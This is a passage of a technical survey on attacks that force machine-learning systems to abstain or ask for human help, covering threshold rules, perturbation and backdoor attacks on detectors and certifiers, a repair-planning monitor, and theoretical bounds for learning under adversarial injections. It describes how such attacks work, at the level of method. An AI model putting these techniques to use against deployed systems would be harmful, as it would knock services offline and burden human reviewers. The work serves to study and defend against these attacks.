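*Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021) gives the example of an image classifier that is about 95% accurate when it has to answer every time. If it abstains on the 20% of images with the lowest confidence, it is about 99.5% accurate on the rest.

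The standard way to choose the threshold is Chow's rule, which goes back to C. K. Chow's work on character recognition in the 1950s. Suppose a wrong answer costs 1, an abstention costs $c$ and a right answer costs nothing. If the most likely class has probability $p_{\max}$, answering costs $1-p_{\max}$ on average, so the classifier should abstain when

$$p_{\max} < 1 - c.$$

With $c = 0.1$, the classifier should answer only if it is at least 90% sure. *ATRO* (Kato, Cui and Fukuhara, 2020) points out that with two classes, there is no incentive to abstain once $c$ reaches one half, because a random guess would do at least as well. This rule differs slightly from the earlier threshold for stopping, because here abstaining incurs a loss of $c$ even when the answer would have been wrong.

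An out-of-distribution detector scores how much each input differs from the system's training data and flags inputs that score above a threshold. Designers can't collect examples of everything strange, so they usually set the threshold using only ordinary inputs, for instance at the score that only 5% of them exceed. The rate of clean abstentions, those on ordinary inputs that no adversary supplied, is then about 5%. But this rate doesn't measure how far below the threshold the other 95% score, and so how much an adversary must raise their scores to make the system abstain.

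### Making the familiar look strange

An attacker can alter a strange input until it looks familiar to such a detector, so that the system answers when it should abstain. *HALO* (2025) labels this attack "OOD→ID". In the reverse attack, "ID→OOD", the attacker alters a familiar input until it looks strange, which forces an abstention.

Both attacks use almost the same calculation. The attacker works out how a small change to each pixel would affect the score, then moves every pixel in the direction that helps the attack. Reversing the sign turns one attack into the other. *HALO* forces softmax-based detectors to abstain by pushing the class probabilities closer together. The same technique also significantly weakened a detector that uses a different kind of score.

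Most research has measured only whether attackers can avoid detection. Researchers turned to detectors because they had failed to build classifiers that correctly label adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to get a wrong label. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) tested whether such inputs could get past ten detectors. In this kind of test, an attack fails if the detector rejects the image, so researchers had little reason to count rejections as damage.

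Some recent work covers attacks that raise the strangeness scores of ordinary inputs and attacks that lower those of strange ones. *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (2026) defines both, and the tests in *RODEO* (2025) use both. Those tests are demanding, but if researchers combine the results into one number, that number doesn't show how many of the failures were needless alarms.

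Ordinary adversarial examples are a poor test for forced abstention because they usually raise a classifier's confidence. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) measured how well softmax confidence separates attacked images from clean ones, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance. With the largest image changes tested, the score was 0.023, because the attack had made the classifier so confident in the wrong class that its confidence was almost always higher on attacked images than on clean ones. A defender who tested only against this kind of attack could wrongly conclude that attacks rarely cause abstentions.

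### A small change that leaves the answer right

Suppose a classifier tells cats from dogs and abstains below 90% confidence. Its confidence in "cat" depends on the gap $z$ between its raw scores for the two classes:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

For one picture of a cat, the gap is 2.5 and the confidence is 92.4%, so the classifier answers correctly. The confidence falls to 90% when the gap shrinks to about 2.2. The label changes to "dog" only when the gap drops below zero.

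Suppose the picture has 1,000 pixels with brightness between 0 and 1, and changing one pixel by $\delta$ moves the gap by $0.1\delta$. An attacker who changes every pixel by $\delta$ in the worst direction lowers the gap by $100\delta$. Ordinary image files store brightness in steps of 1/255. Changing every pixel by one step lowers the gap by 0.39 and the confidence to 89.2%, so the classifier abstains, although its best guess is still "cat". To change the label to "dog", the attacker would have to change every pixel by seven steps.

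The difference is smaller for a picture that starts well above the threshold. If the initial confidence were 99.9%, the attacker would need 13 steps to force an abstention and 18 to change the label. Real networks don't respond this simply, but as long as the network has to lose confidence in the right class before it picks a wrong one, an abstention takes a smaller change to the picture than an error.

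### What attacks have achieved

Galil and El-Yaniv built an attack that lowers a classifier's confidence in its correct predictions and raises its confidence in wrong ones, without changing any of the predicted labels. Whenever a change to the input would alter the label, the attack halves the change and tries again.

They tested it on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The attacker could see only the target's labels, so they used ten substitute models to work out the changes. The accuracy of ResNet50, a common network, stayed at 76.01%, but its selective risk, averaged over all levels of coverage, rose from about 7% to 44%. The average change to a pixel was less than one brightness step. The substitutes were also ResNet50 models, which probably helped the attack. For four other kinds of network, the average selective risk rose to between 2.6 and 3.1 times its original value.

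The attack also worked on SelectiveNet, a design that learns when to abstain. One version answered 77.8% of the images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and 0.67% of those answers were wrong. After the attack, with the same share of images answered, 8.29% were wrong. The table applies these rates to the 10,000 test images.

| | Before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Answers given | 7,780 | 7,780 |
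| Wrong answers given | about 52 | about 645 |
| Abstentions | 2,220 | 2,220 |
| Abstentions that prevented a wrong answer | about 594 | about 1 |

About 27% of the abstentions prevented a mistake before the attack, and almost none did after it. The test fixed the number of abstentions, but a deployed system with a fixed threshold could also abstain more often under attack.

Galil and El-Yaniv acknowledge that their attacker needs to know the right labels, or have another accurate model, to decide which scores to raise and which to lower. Someone who only wants abstentions could lower every score without knowing the labels. The attacker still has to edit the digital image, which a person standing at the roadside can't do.

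An attacker can also plant the weakness in advance by tampering with the training data. *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2021) studies certifiers, programs that try to prove that no small change to an input would alter its label. If the proof fails, the system abstains. The attacker alters the training data so that a certain mark on an input makes the proof fail, even if the label is correct. The model behaves normally in testing because the test inputs don't contain the mark.

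Tampering with 1% of the training data reduced the share of inputs with a successful proof by up to 95 percentage points. Lorenz and colleagues say they were the first to show that an adversary can deliberately trigger such fallbacks. The existing defences they adapted had little or no effect. In earlier experiments, stickers on traffic signs activated ordinary backdoors, so this kind of attacker may not need access to the image file. *Confidential Guardian* (2025) lists heavier reliance on costly human intervention as one of the attack's effects.

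The most direct recent measurement comes from industrial maintenance. In *ConfGuard*, Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026) built a monitor for software that estimates a machine's remaining life and lets a language model order repairs. The monitor checks each estimate against the physical rule that, once wear sets in, remaining life should fall by one cycle with each cycle of operation and never rise. If an estimate breaks the rule by more than a set tolerance, the monitor abstains and refers the decision to a human planner. The software isn't a classifier, since it estimates a number instead of choosing a category, but the designers again set the tolerance from undisturbed data.

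The researchers aimed for the monitor to abstain on at most 5% of an undisturbed machine's readings, and in testing it abstained on 2.7%. When an attacker altered the sensor data to make it abstain, it did so on 96.1% of queries. The 5% limit was still mathematically correct because it covered only undisturbed machines. In the researchers' cost model, the attack raised the cost of human review from $3.60 to $43 per decision.

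Many of these abstentions were probably justified, even though the attacker forced them. The attacker had distorted the estimate badly enough to break the physical rule, so acting on it could have led to a wrong repair order. Arunkumar and colleagues offer no defence, but they note that a sudden rise in abstentions across a fleet would alert the operator. This could help catch the attacker, but the operator still wouldn't know how long the machines will last.

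These figures come from particular attacks, and a stronger attack might do more damage. *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (2026) instead proves worst-case bounds for streams of inputs.

### Should a rejection count as a success?

If an attacker slightly alters a picture and the classifier abstains, a researcher who studies evasion may count this as a successful defense because the classifier avoided a wrong label, but whoever needed the answer still does not get it.

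*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) uses a metric that permits rejection. A classifier succeeds on an image if it labels the original correctly and either correctly labels or rejects every altered version within distance $\epsilon$, the largest change the attacker may make. It can't succeed by rejecting everything, because it has to label the originals, but it can reject every altered version, however slight the change, without lowering its score.

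*Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (Chen, Raghuram and colleagues, 2023) shows that a defence can do well on the permissive metric and still be easy to force into abstaining. On handwritten digits, a defence called CCAT scored 75.5% on that metric, with changes of up to 0.4 allowed on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, and rejected only 1.82% of the unaltered digits. Yet the researchers could make it abstain on 99.3% of the test images with changes of 0.02 or less, so anyone able to make such small changes could have put it almost completely out of service.

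They therefore charge for rejections according to the size $r$ of the change. Their step loss charges the full penalty of 1 up to some fraction $\alpha_0$ of the limit, and nothing beyond it. Their ramp loss falls gradually:

$$\text{loss}(r) = \left(1-\frac{r}{\epsilon}\right)^t.$$

Kato and colleagues had earlier assigned the same loss $c$ to every rejection, whether or not someone had altered the input. The next table shows the loss under each system when an attacker picks the worst altered version of one image.

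| What the attacker can cause | Permissive metric | Step loss, $\alpha_0 = 0.1$ | Ramp loss, $t = 2$ | Flat cost, $c = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, every answer is right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rejection, with a change of at least 5% of the limit | 0 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.1 |
| Rejection, with a change of at least 90% of the limit | 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| A wrong answer | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

On CIFAR-10, CCAT's average loss was 0.723 when only rejections of unaltered images counted. It rose to 1.000, the maximum, when the step loss included changes of up to 5% of the limit. Those changes are less than half a brightness step, too small for an ordinary image file to store, so the practical danger is smaller than the loss suggests. The result for handwritten digits is more convincing because a change of 0.02 is about five brightness steps.

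Chen and colleagues also built a defence that rejects an image if a slight further change would alter its label. Its loss on CIFAR-10 was 0.433 on both versions of the test, compared with 0.500 for the best competing method.

The ramp loss penalizes rejection less when the change to the input is large, because such inputs are harder to classify and rejection may be the best remaining option. That is a sensible way to judge a classifier, but it doesn't measure what an adversary gains. In the paper's example, a car that rejects an altered speed limit sign may need a person to adjust its speed. That takes the person the same time whether the attacker changed the sign slightly or a lot. An adversary who wants the car to ask for help would make the largest change allowed, for which the ramp loss is zero.

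A flat cost measures loss of service better, provided that $c$ reflects the actual harm of an abstention. The stratified loss is more useful to a designer who wants to know which rejections a better classifier could avoid. Researchers could serve both purposes by reporting, for each size of change to the input, how often an attacker can force an abstention and how often an attacker can force a wrong answer. Chen and colleagues' robustness curve partly does this, because one end of it counts every rejection as an error.

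### Why small changes need not cause abstentions

Tramèr proved that anyone with a robust detector could, given enough computing power, turn it into a robust classifier. Suppose that a detector passes the permissive test on an image for all changes up to $\epsilon$. Then a classifier can label every altered version within $\epsilon/2$ correctly, as follows:

1. Run the detector on the altered image. If it gives a label, use that label.
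2. If it rejects the image, search all images within $\epsilon/2$ of it for one that the detector accepts, and use the label of that image.

The search always succeeds, because the original image is within $\epsilon/2$ and the detector accepts it. Any image the search finds is at most $\epsilon/2 + \epsilon/2 = \epsilon$ from the original. The detector must either reject or correctly label every image within that distance, and it accepted this one, so the label is correct. The argument resembles the standard result that an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

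The theorem supports Chen and colleagues' objection to free rejection. A detector robust up to $\epsilon$ contains enough information to find the right label for inputs changed by less than $\epsilon/2$, so in principle it doesn't need to reject them. In practice, searching for the label is far too slow for a neural network. Tramèr also proved the converse, that a classifier robust up to $\epsilon/2$ yields a slow detector robust up to $\epsilon$.

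Tramèr used the result to check published claims. One detector supposedly achieved 75% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for changes up to 2.9 in a standard measure of distance. If so, a slow classifier could achieve 75% for changes up to 1.45, where the best known classifier reached only 30%. The results reported for 12 of the 14 detectors he examined implied a similar breakthrough, which none of the designers had claimed. Most of the detectors had been tested only against attacks not adapted to them, and stronger attacks later defeated many of them.

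Slow methods may be much more robust than fast ones, in which case some of the claims could be true. Tramèr thinks this is unlikely, because a lack of training data seems to limit robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power does.

### The cost of abstaining more readily

A designer can make wrong answers rarer by having the classifier abstain on more inputs. In *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining*, Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2021) proved that enlarging the region in which the classifier abstains, while keeping the boundary between two classes fixed, lowers the adversarial error but raises the nominal error. Their adversarial error counts only wrong answers on altered inputs, while their nominal error counts both wrong answers and abstentions on unaltered inputs.

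The proof is that some unaltered inputs in the added region had the right label and now count as errors, while some altered inputs there had the wrong label and no longer count as errors. This happens however the designer chooses the region.

The second half of the result depends on not penalizing abstentions on altered inputs. Al Makdah and colleagues justify this choice by saying that the classifier has avoided an attack, though they accept that other definitions are possible. If forced abstentions are penalized too, enlarging the abstention region can worsen performance on both altered and unaltered inputs, because it also makes abstentions easier to force. In the cat example, raising the threshold from 90% to 92% means the attacker has to lower the gap by only 0.06 instead of 0.30.

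If an abstention is a tenth as bad as a wrong answer, abstaining is worthwhile only when it prevents a mistake more than one time in ten. SelectiveNet's abstentions met that standard before the attack, when 27% of them prevented a mistake. After the attack, the operator would have done better to turn abstention off.

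## How much abstention an adversary can force

Some researchers have looked for limits on forced abstention that hold against every attack. They found that if a system learns from feedback and is told what ordinary inputs look like, an adversary can make it abstain on only a very small number of other people's inputs, however many strange inputs the adversary sends. But these limits don't count abstentions on the adversary's own inputs, and ignoring those is often unrealistic for a driverless car or a system backed by human reviewers.

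### A stream with inserted inputs

*Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) introduced the standard model. A learner receives $T$ inputs one at a time. Ordinary inputs come at random from a fixed distribution, but before any round the adversary can choose to insert an input of their own instead, as often as they like. The learner either gives the input one of two labels or abstains. It then sees the true label, even for inserted inputs, but never finds out which inputs the adversary inserted.

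The learner's total error is

$$\text{mistakes on all inputs} + \text{abstentions on ordinary inputs}.$$

The second term counts only abstentions on clean inputs, so abstaining on an inserted input is not penalized. Heinzler (2025) points out in *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* that the learner can't calculate its own error, because it doesn't know which of its abstentions were on clean inputs.

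### Closing in on a threshold

Suppose a machine part breaks above some unknown load between 0 and 1, and the learner has to predict whether the part will survive a given load. Each hypothesis is a possible breaking point, or threshold.

The VC dimension $d$ measures how flexible a set of hypotheses is. It is the largest number of inputs that the hypotheses can label in every possible way. A threshold can label a single load either "survives" or "breaks", but no threshold can label the smaller of two loads "breaks" and the larger "survives", so $d = 1$. For rectangles in a plane that have sides parallel to the axes and label the points inside them differently from those outside, $d = 4$. When all inputs are ordinary, a finite VC dimension is enough for a learner to make few mistakes.

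An adversary can defeat a learner that always has to answer, even when $d = 1$. Suppose the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the adversary knows where it is. The adversary first inserts a load of 0.5, and the learner's answer has a 50% chance of being wrong. The true label then shows which half contains the threshold, so the adversary inserts the midpoint of that half next, and repeats this each round. The unresolved interval keeps shrinking but never disappears, so the learner makes about 500 mistakes over 1,000 rounds, even though every label it saw was correct.

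A learner that abstains inside the unresolved interval makes no mistakes, and ordinary inputs rarely fall there. The $n$th ordinary input can fall there only if it is closer to the threshold than every earlier ordinary input on the same side. At most two of the first $n$ ordinary inputs are the closest on their side, and they arrive in random order, so the $n$th is one of them with probability at most $2/n$. Over a million rounds, the expected number of abstentions on ordinary inputs is therefore at most about 28. Inserted inputs can't increase this bound, because each one comes with a true label and can only narrow the interval.

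This strategy fails for some equally simple problems. Suppose the part survives only within some range of loads, and it has broken in every test so far. A narrow safe range could still lie between any two tested loads, so a learner that is allowed no mistakes must abstain on every new load. The learner has to risk some mistakes to be useful.

### Guessing when a mistake would teach a lot

Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, describe a learner that guesses only when a mistake would remove much of its uncertainty. Let $V$ be the set of hypotheses that it has not ruled out. Let $\rho_k(V)$ be the probability that the hypotheses in $V$ can label $k$ fresh ordinary inputs in every possible way. The remaining uncertainty is

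$$\Theta(V) = \sum_{k=0}^{d} \beta^k \rho_k(V),$$

where $\beta$ is a positive number that the designer chooses. For each input, the learner does the following:

1. It calculates how much uncertainty would remain if the label were 0, and how much if it were 1.
2. If both amounts are more than three-quarters of the current uncertainty, it abstains.
3. Otherwise, it predicts the label that would leave more uncertainty.
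4. If the prediction is wrong, it rules out every hypothesis that would have made the same mistake.

In step 3, the learner predicts the label it would learn less from, so that it learns more if the prediction is wrong.

In the machine example, suppose that ordinary loads are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the unresolved interval has width $w$. The uncertainty is then $1 + \beta w$. If the adversary inserts the midpoint, either label leaves $1 + \beta w/2$, which is more than three-quarters of the total only when $w < 1/\beta$. The learner therefore guesses the midpoint's label until the interval is that narrow, and each mistake halves the interval. Once the learner starts abstaining, an ordinary load has less than a $1/\beta$ chance of landing in the interval. With $\beta = T = 1{,}000{,}000$, the midpoint attack can cause about 20 mistakes, compared with about 500,000 for a learner that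 always answers. The expected number of clean abstentions is less than one.

The limit on mistakes for any $d$ follows from how far the uncertainty can fall. It starts at no more than $(1+\beta)^d$ and never drops below 1, because the learner never rules out the true hypothesis. Each mistake reduces it to at most three-quarters of its previous value. After $M$ mistakes,

$$1 \le \left(\tfrac{3}{4}\right)^M (1+\beta)^d, \quad\text{so}\quad M \le \frac{d \log(1+\beta)}{\log(4/3)}.$$

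Ordinary inputs rarely cause an abstention. If the learner abstains on a new input $x$, the amounts left by the two labels add up to more than $\tfrac{3}{2}\Theta(V)$, so they overlap by more than $\Theta(V)/2$. The overlap comes from groups of inputs that the hypotheses could still label in every way whichever label $x$ received. Adding $x$ to any such group gives a larger group that the hypotheses could also label in every way. A group with one more member has $\beta$ times the weight in $\Theta(V)$, so for an ordinary $x$, the overlap averages at most $\Theta(V)/\beta$. By Markov's inequality, it exceeds $\Theta(V)/2$ with probability at most $2/\beta$. Over $T$ rounds, the expected number of clean abstentions is therefore at most $2T/\beta$.

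### The limits when the learner knows what is ordinary

The designer can use $\beta$ to trade mistakes against abstentions. The table gives both limits for $d = 10$ and a million rounds.

| $\beta$ | Most mistakes possible | Limit on expected clean abstentions |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 160 | 20,000 |
| 10,000 | about 320 | 200 |
| 1,000,000 | about 480 | 2 |
| 100,000,000 | about 640 | 0.02 |

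With $\beta = T$, the adversary can cause at most about 480 mistakes and an average of two clean abstentions, whether they insert ten inputs or 900,000. The limits hold even if the adversary reacts to everything the learner does. The learner doesn't need to see the true label after an abstention, because it updates only after mistakes.

The earlier algorithm by Goel and colleagues made at most $d^2 \log T$ mistakes and abstained on at most $6d$ clean inputs, or about 1,400 and 60 in this example. They conjectured that $d^2$ could be reduced to $d$, and Blanchard and colleagues proved this.

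All of this requires the learner to know the distribution of ordinary inputs, which is a very strong assumption. *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* notes that the calculations need exact probabilities, and that the obvious way of estimating them could take a number of samples that grows like $T$ raised to a multiple of $d$. With $d = 10$ and a million rounds, that number has dozens of digits. Clean records from before an attack would give an operator only an approximation of the distribution.

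### Learning from a contaminated history

A learner that doesn't know the distribution has to rely on the inputs it has seen, some of which the adversary chose, so it can't simply estimate $\rho_k(V)$ from past frequencies. If the adversary inserts many copies of an input whose label is already known, the share of past inputs that look uncertain falls towards zero, even though the learner has learned nothing new.

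Blanchard and colleagues therefore use a sum instead of an average. Their learner looks for groups of past inputs whose labels it couldn't have inferred from the rest of the history, and adds up a weight for each group. Extra copies of a known input don't dilute this total. The learner then applies the same three-quarters rule.

The count can grow as inputs arrive, which weakens the limit on mistakes. In a simplified version of the algorithm, each round multiplies the count by at most $1+\beta$, while each mistake still cuts it to three-quarters or less of its previous value. The number of mistakes over $T$ rounds is therefore at most roughly proportional to $\beta T$ when $\beta$ is small.

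The limit on clean abstentions depends on the ordinary inputs arriving in random order. In any history, only about $2d/\beta$ inputs would each have made the learner abstain if moved to the end. The $i$th ordinary input is equally likely to be any of the first $i$, so the learner abstains on it with probability at most about $2d/(\beta i)$. The adversary must fix the insertions in advance for this argument to hold, because insertions chosen in response to earlier inputs would change with the order of the ordinary inputs.

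With the full algorithm, the designer can pick any $\alpha$ from 0 up to but not including 1 and get

$$\text{mistakes of order } T^{\alpha}, \qquad \text{clean abstentions of order } d\,T^{1-\alpha}.$$

Balancing the two gives a total of order $\sqrt{dT}$. Not knowing the distribution makes the total grow with the square root of $T$ instead of its logarithm.

No algorithm can avoid this growth. *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* proves it for $d = 1$ with a tree in which each point has many children. A hidden path runs down the tree from the root, and the learner must decide whether each input lies on it. With a million rounds, the proof uses 1,000 blocks of 1,000 rounds, and the inputs in each block are random children of the next point on the path. One randomly chosen block contains the ordinary inputs, and the adversary inserts the rest. The blocks look alike, so each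 abstention has a 1 in 1,000 chance of falling in the ordinary block and counting as an error. If the learner guesses that an unfamiliar child is off the path, it has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong. There are hundreds of thousands of unfamiliar children, so the expected number of errors is in the hundreds either way.

Blanchard and colleagues extended the argument to any $d$. They proved that if a learner has at most $A$ expected clean abstentions, some adversary can force it to make on the order of $dT/A$ mistakes. This matches their algorithm's performance only in how fast the errors grow. For $d = 10$ and a million rounds, their lower bound guarantees only about three errors in total, while their upper bound with $\beta = \sqrt{d/T}$ allows about 21,500 mistakes. The true figure for the best learner could be anywhere in between.

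### Adversaries who watch and react

An adversary can fix the insertions in advance, for example by leaving boxes along a road overnight. An adaptive adversary, probably the more realistic threat, stands by the road and moves a box whenever the car recovers.

If the learner knows the distribution, the limits above hold against adaptive adversaries for every set of hypotheses with a finite VC dimension. If it doesn't, Blanchard and colleagues have a comparable result only for sets with a finite "reduction dimension". This means, roughly, that a limited number of labelled examples can narrow down the hypotheses in only a limited number of ways. Linear classifiers, which separate two categories with a straight line or its equivalent in higher dimensions, meet this condition. It is an open question whether every set with a finite VC dimension is learnable against an adaptive adversary when the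 distribution is unknown.

The limit on mistakes for linear classifiers grows at almost the best possible rate, but it is large. With $p$ measurements per input and $T$ rounds, it includes a term of order $p^5 \log^5 T$. For two measurements and a million rounds, that term is about 16 million before any constant factor. Unless the constant is small, the limit is higher than the number of rounds, so it guarantees nothing.

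### From batches to streams

*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) began this research with a learner that receives all its test inputs at once. The learner gets $n$ labelled training examples drawn from the ordinary distribution, then $n$ unlabelled test inputs. The adversary knows exactly how the classifier works and may choose every test input.

An adversary who finds one input that the classifier gets wrong can submit it a thousand times. Each copy looks normal on its own, but a dense cluster of test inputs is suspicious if the training data has no similar cluster. The Rejectron algorithm finds such clusters by searching for a second classifier that agrees with the first on the training examples but disagrees with it on many test inputs. It then rejects the inputs on which the two disagree.

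Goldwasser and colleagues count a rejection as false if the adversary left the input unmodified. They can't limit total rejections, because the learner should reject most inputs if most come from the adversary. They prove that the rates of mistakes and false rejections are at most of order $\sqrt{d/n}$, apart from logarithmic factors, and that no algorithm can do fundamentally better. Over $n$ inputs, the total is of order $\sqrt{dn}$, the same growth later researchers found for streams.

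A content filter could use such a method to check the day's images every night, but a car has to respond to a box in the road immediately. Goel and colleagues removed the need for a batch in 2023, but their learner required a known distribution for most sets of hypotheses. For unknown distributions, they had results only for sets with $d = 1$ and for rectangles.

*Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (Yu and Blanchard, February 2026) gave the first algorithm that works for every set with a finite VC dimension without knowing the distribution, provided that the adversary fixes the insertions in advance. The algorithm builds many candidate collections of past inputs, at least one of which contains only ordinary inputs. It trains a learner on each collection and combines them to perform almost as well as the learner trained on clean data. Blanchard and colleagues later made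 these collections unnecessary by counting uncertain groups, except against adaptive adversaries.

| Work | What the learner knows | Mistakes | Clean abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goel and colleagues | Distribution | $d^2 \log T$ | $6d$ |
| Blanchard and colleagues | Distribution | order $d \log T$ | 2 |
| Yu and Blanchard | Past inputs only | order $T^{3\alpha}$ | order $d^2 T^{1-\alpha}$, with a logarithmic factor |
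| Blanchard and colleagues | Past inputs only | order $T^{\alpha}$ | order $d\,T^{1-\alpha}$ |

Ignoring $d$, logarithms and constants, the total in Yu and Blanchard's result grows like $T^{3/4}$ with the best balance, or about 32,000 for a million rounds. The total in the newer result grows like $T^{1/2}$, or 1,000 for a million rounds.

### When abstaining on an inserted input is not free

Blanchard and colleagues give a good example of an abstention that leaves a system no worse off than if it never guessed. To save time, a processor can guess which branch a program will take and start work on it early. If it abstains, it waits until it knows the branch, as a processor without this feature always would. An adversary who writes a program that makes the processor abstain only loses that program the time a correct guess would have saved.

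Other examples are less convincing. Goel and colleagues suggest that a self-driving car in unfamiliar conditions could hand control to the driver, but a robotaxi has no driver. Yu and Blanchard say an abstention could prompt human review, which takes up a reviewer's time even if the input came from an adversary. They defend abstention without penalty as "essentially necessary" for meaningful guarantees when much of the data may be corrupted. That may be true mathematically, but it doesn't reduce the time reviewers spend on those inputs.

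If each abstention in the threshold example adds $c$ to the learner's loss and each mistake adds 1, then each midpoint the adversary inserts adds $c$ when the learner abstains and an average of one half when it answers. The loss grows in proportion to the number of insertions. If $c = 0.1$, 50,000 insertions add at least 5,000 to the loss, whatever algorithm the learner uses.

Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, charge for every abstention in the batch setting. They prove that a learner can do about as well as if it knew which inputs the adversary had altered and abstained on exactly those. With high probability, its average loss per input is at most

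$$c \times \text{(share of inputs altered)} + \frac{2d \log_2 (2n) + \log_2 (1/\delta)}{n},$$

where $\delta$ is the chance that the limit fails. Suppose that an adversary alters 5% of a million inputs, with $d = 10$, $c = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.01$. The limit on the total loss is then 5,000 for the altered inputs and about 425 for everything else. Blanchard and colleagues' model would leave out the 5,000 if it came from abstentions.

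An attacker who wants a system out of service is trying to cause those abstentions. Excluding them from the model is reasonable only if they affect only the adversary, but a robotaxi that stops for a planted box affects other people too.

The model also assumes that an abstention in one round has no effect on the next. But a stopped car can't respond to the empty road ahead until it recovers, so an adversary who plants a new box at each restart can keep it stopped all day. Each stop is a response to an inserted input, so the car has no clean abstentions and, by the model's measure, a perfect record. Ordinary users likewise have to wait while a reviewer handles inserted inputs, even if only two of those users need a review.

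Altered inputs cause a similar problem. If someone uses an attack like Galil and El-Yaniv's to make a classifier abstain on a genuine customer's picture, that customer gets no answer. But in the model, the altered picture counts as inserted, so abstaining on it carries no penalty. The limits on clean abstentions therefore don't restrict this attack. They only prevent the attacker from doing much additional harm to customers whose pictures are left unaltered.

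### Correct labels and a suitable set of hypotheses

The results also require every label to be correct. A single wrong label could make the learner rule out the true hypothesis, and the limit on mistakes would no longer hold. Heinzler extended the stream model to random label errors, but only for thresholds. In the batch setting, Goldwasser and colleagues showed that if even the best hypothesis is wrong on a share $\eta$ of inputs, no learner can guarantee a combined rate of mistakes and false rejections below the order of $\sqrt{\eta}$. If $\eta$ is 1%, the combined rate could be around 10%.

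Ordinary inputs also have to keep coming from the same distribution. Goldwasser and colleagues mention that a lung-scan system trained before 2019 would never have seen signs of COVID-19. In the stream model, scans showing the new disease could count only as inserted inputs, so the learner could abstain on every COVID patient without penalty, though a hospital would hardly consider those abstentions harmless.

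Finally, the true rule has to belong to a set of hypotheses with a small VC dimension. A modern neural network has millions of adjustable weights, and its VC dimension is usually at least that large. With $d = 1{,}000{,}000$ and $\beta = T = 1{,}000{,}000$, the limit for a known distribution is about 48 million mistakes, which is meaningless over only a million rounds. Blanchard and colleagues also expect the running time to grow exponentially with $d$, so the calculations would become impractical at much smaller values of $d$. Their results apply most directly to a simple rule with a few inputs, such as a limit on load or temperature.

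## Agents that ask for help and an adversary who keeps them asking

Some systems ask a person what to do when they are uncertain. Each question takes up that person's time, even if an adversary provoked it. The injection model is therefore little help here, because it does not count abstentions on the adversary's own inputs. Other models count every question. In those models, the adversary eventually runs out of ways to provoke questions if each answer permanently removes some of the system's uncertainty.

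### Learning without a single mistake

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) proposed a model in which a learner must either give the right answer or admit that it doesn't know. If it admits this, it then sees the right answer. A single wrong answer makes the whole run a failure. An adversary chooses both the true rule and every input.

*Online Learning with Abstention* (2017) treats this as the case where a mistake carries infinite loss. In the earlier formula for when to stop, an infinite $H$ lowers the threshold to zero, so any doubt is enough reason to ask.

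Suppose there are $n$ candidate rules, one of which is true. The learner keeps a list of the rules that fit every answer so far. If they all agree about a new input, it gives their answer. If they disagree, it says it doesn't know, and the right answer then eliminates at least one rule. The true rule always stays on the list, so the learner says it doesn't know at most $n-1$ times.

Li and colleagues illustrate this with a bar where a fight breaks out whenever a certain troublemaker is present, unless a certain peacemaker is there too. Ten regulars make 90 possible pairs of troublemaker and peacemaker, so the learner has to admit ignorance at most 89 times. A learner that memorised the outcome for each group of customers separately might have to do so 1,024 times.

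An adversary can get many admissions of ignorance by asking about inputs that teach the learner little. Suppose a machine part's load limit is an unknown whole number of kilograms from 1 to 1,000. Asking about a load near 500 kg rules out about half the possible limits. If the limit is 1 kg, an adversary who starts at 1,000 kg and works down one kilogram at a time rules out only one possible limit per question and gets 999 admissions.

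If the limit can be any fraction of a kilogram, the adversary never has to stop, because the unresolved interval never disappears. But an infinite number of candidates doesn't always let the adversary continue forever. If the learner has to predict the distance to an unknown point on a map, three admissions are enough to locate it.

### Fewer questions in exchange for a few mistakes

Suppose one 20-digit binary code opens a lock, and a learner must predict whether each code it receives will work. If it isn't allowed any mistakes, it could have to say "I don't know" 1,048,575 times. If it always predicts "no", it makes one mistake and then knows the code. *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* (Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, 2010) uses this kind of problem to argue for allowing a few mistakes.

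With one mistake allowed, the learner counts how many of the $n$ candidates predict each answer. If the smaller group has at least $\sqrt{n}$ members, it admits ignorance. Otherwise, it gives the larger group's answer. Each admission eliminates at least $\sqrt{n}$ candidates, so there can be at most $\sqrt{n}$ admissions before the mistake. The mistake leaves fewer than $\sqrt{n}$ candidates, and the learner can then use the earlier method. The total is at most $2\sqrt{n}$. With $k$ mistakes allowed, the limit is

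$$(k+1)\,n^{1/(k+1)}.$$

For a million candidates, it falls quickly:

| Mistakes allowed | Most admissions needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 999,999 |
| 1 | 2,000 |
| 2 | 300 |
| 3 | about 126 |
| 5 | 60 |
| 20 | 0 |

The adversary who asks about 1,000 kg now gets an answer instead of an admission, because 999 of the 1,000 candidates predict that the part will break. To cause an admission at the start, the adversary has to ask a question that eliminates at least 32 candidates.

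This tradeoff is worthwhile if a mistake means trying the wrong code, but not if it means driving into someone. It also fails when the part's limit can be any fraction of a kilogram. The adversary can then make every answer wrong, so once the learner has used up its allowed mistakes, it has to answer "I don't know" every time.

### The pessimistic agent

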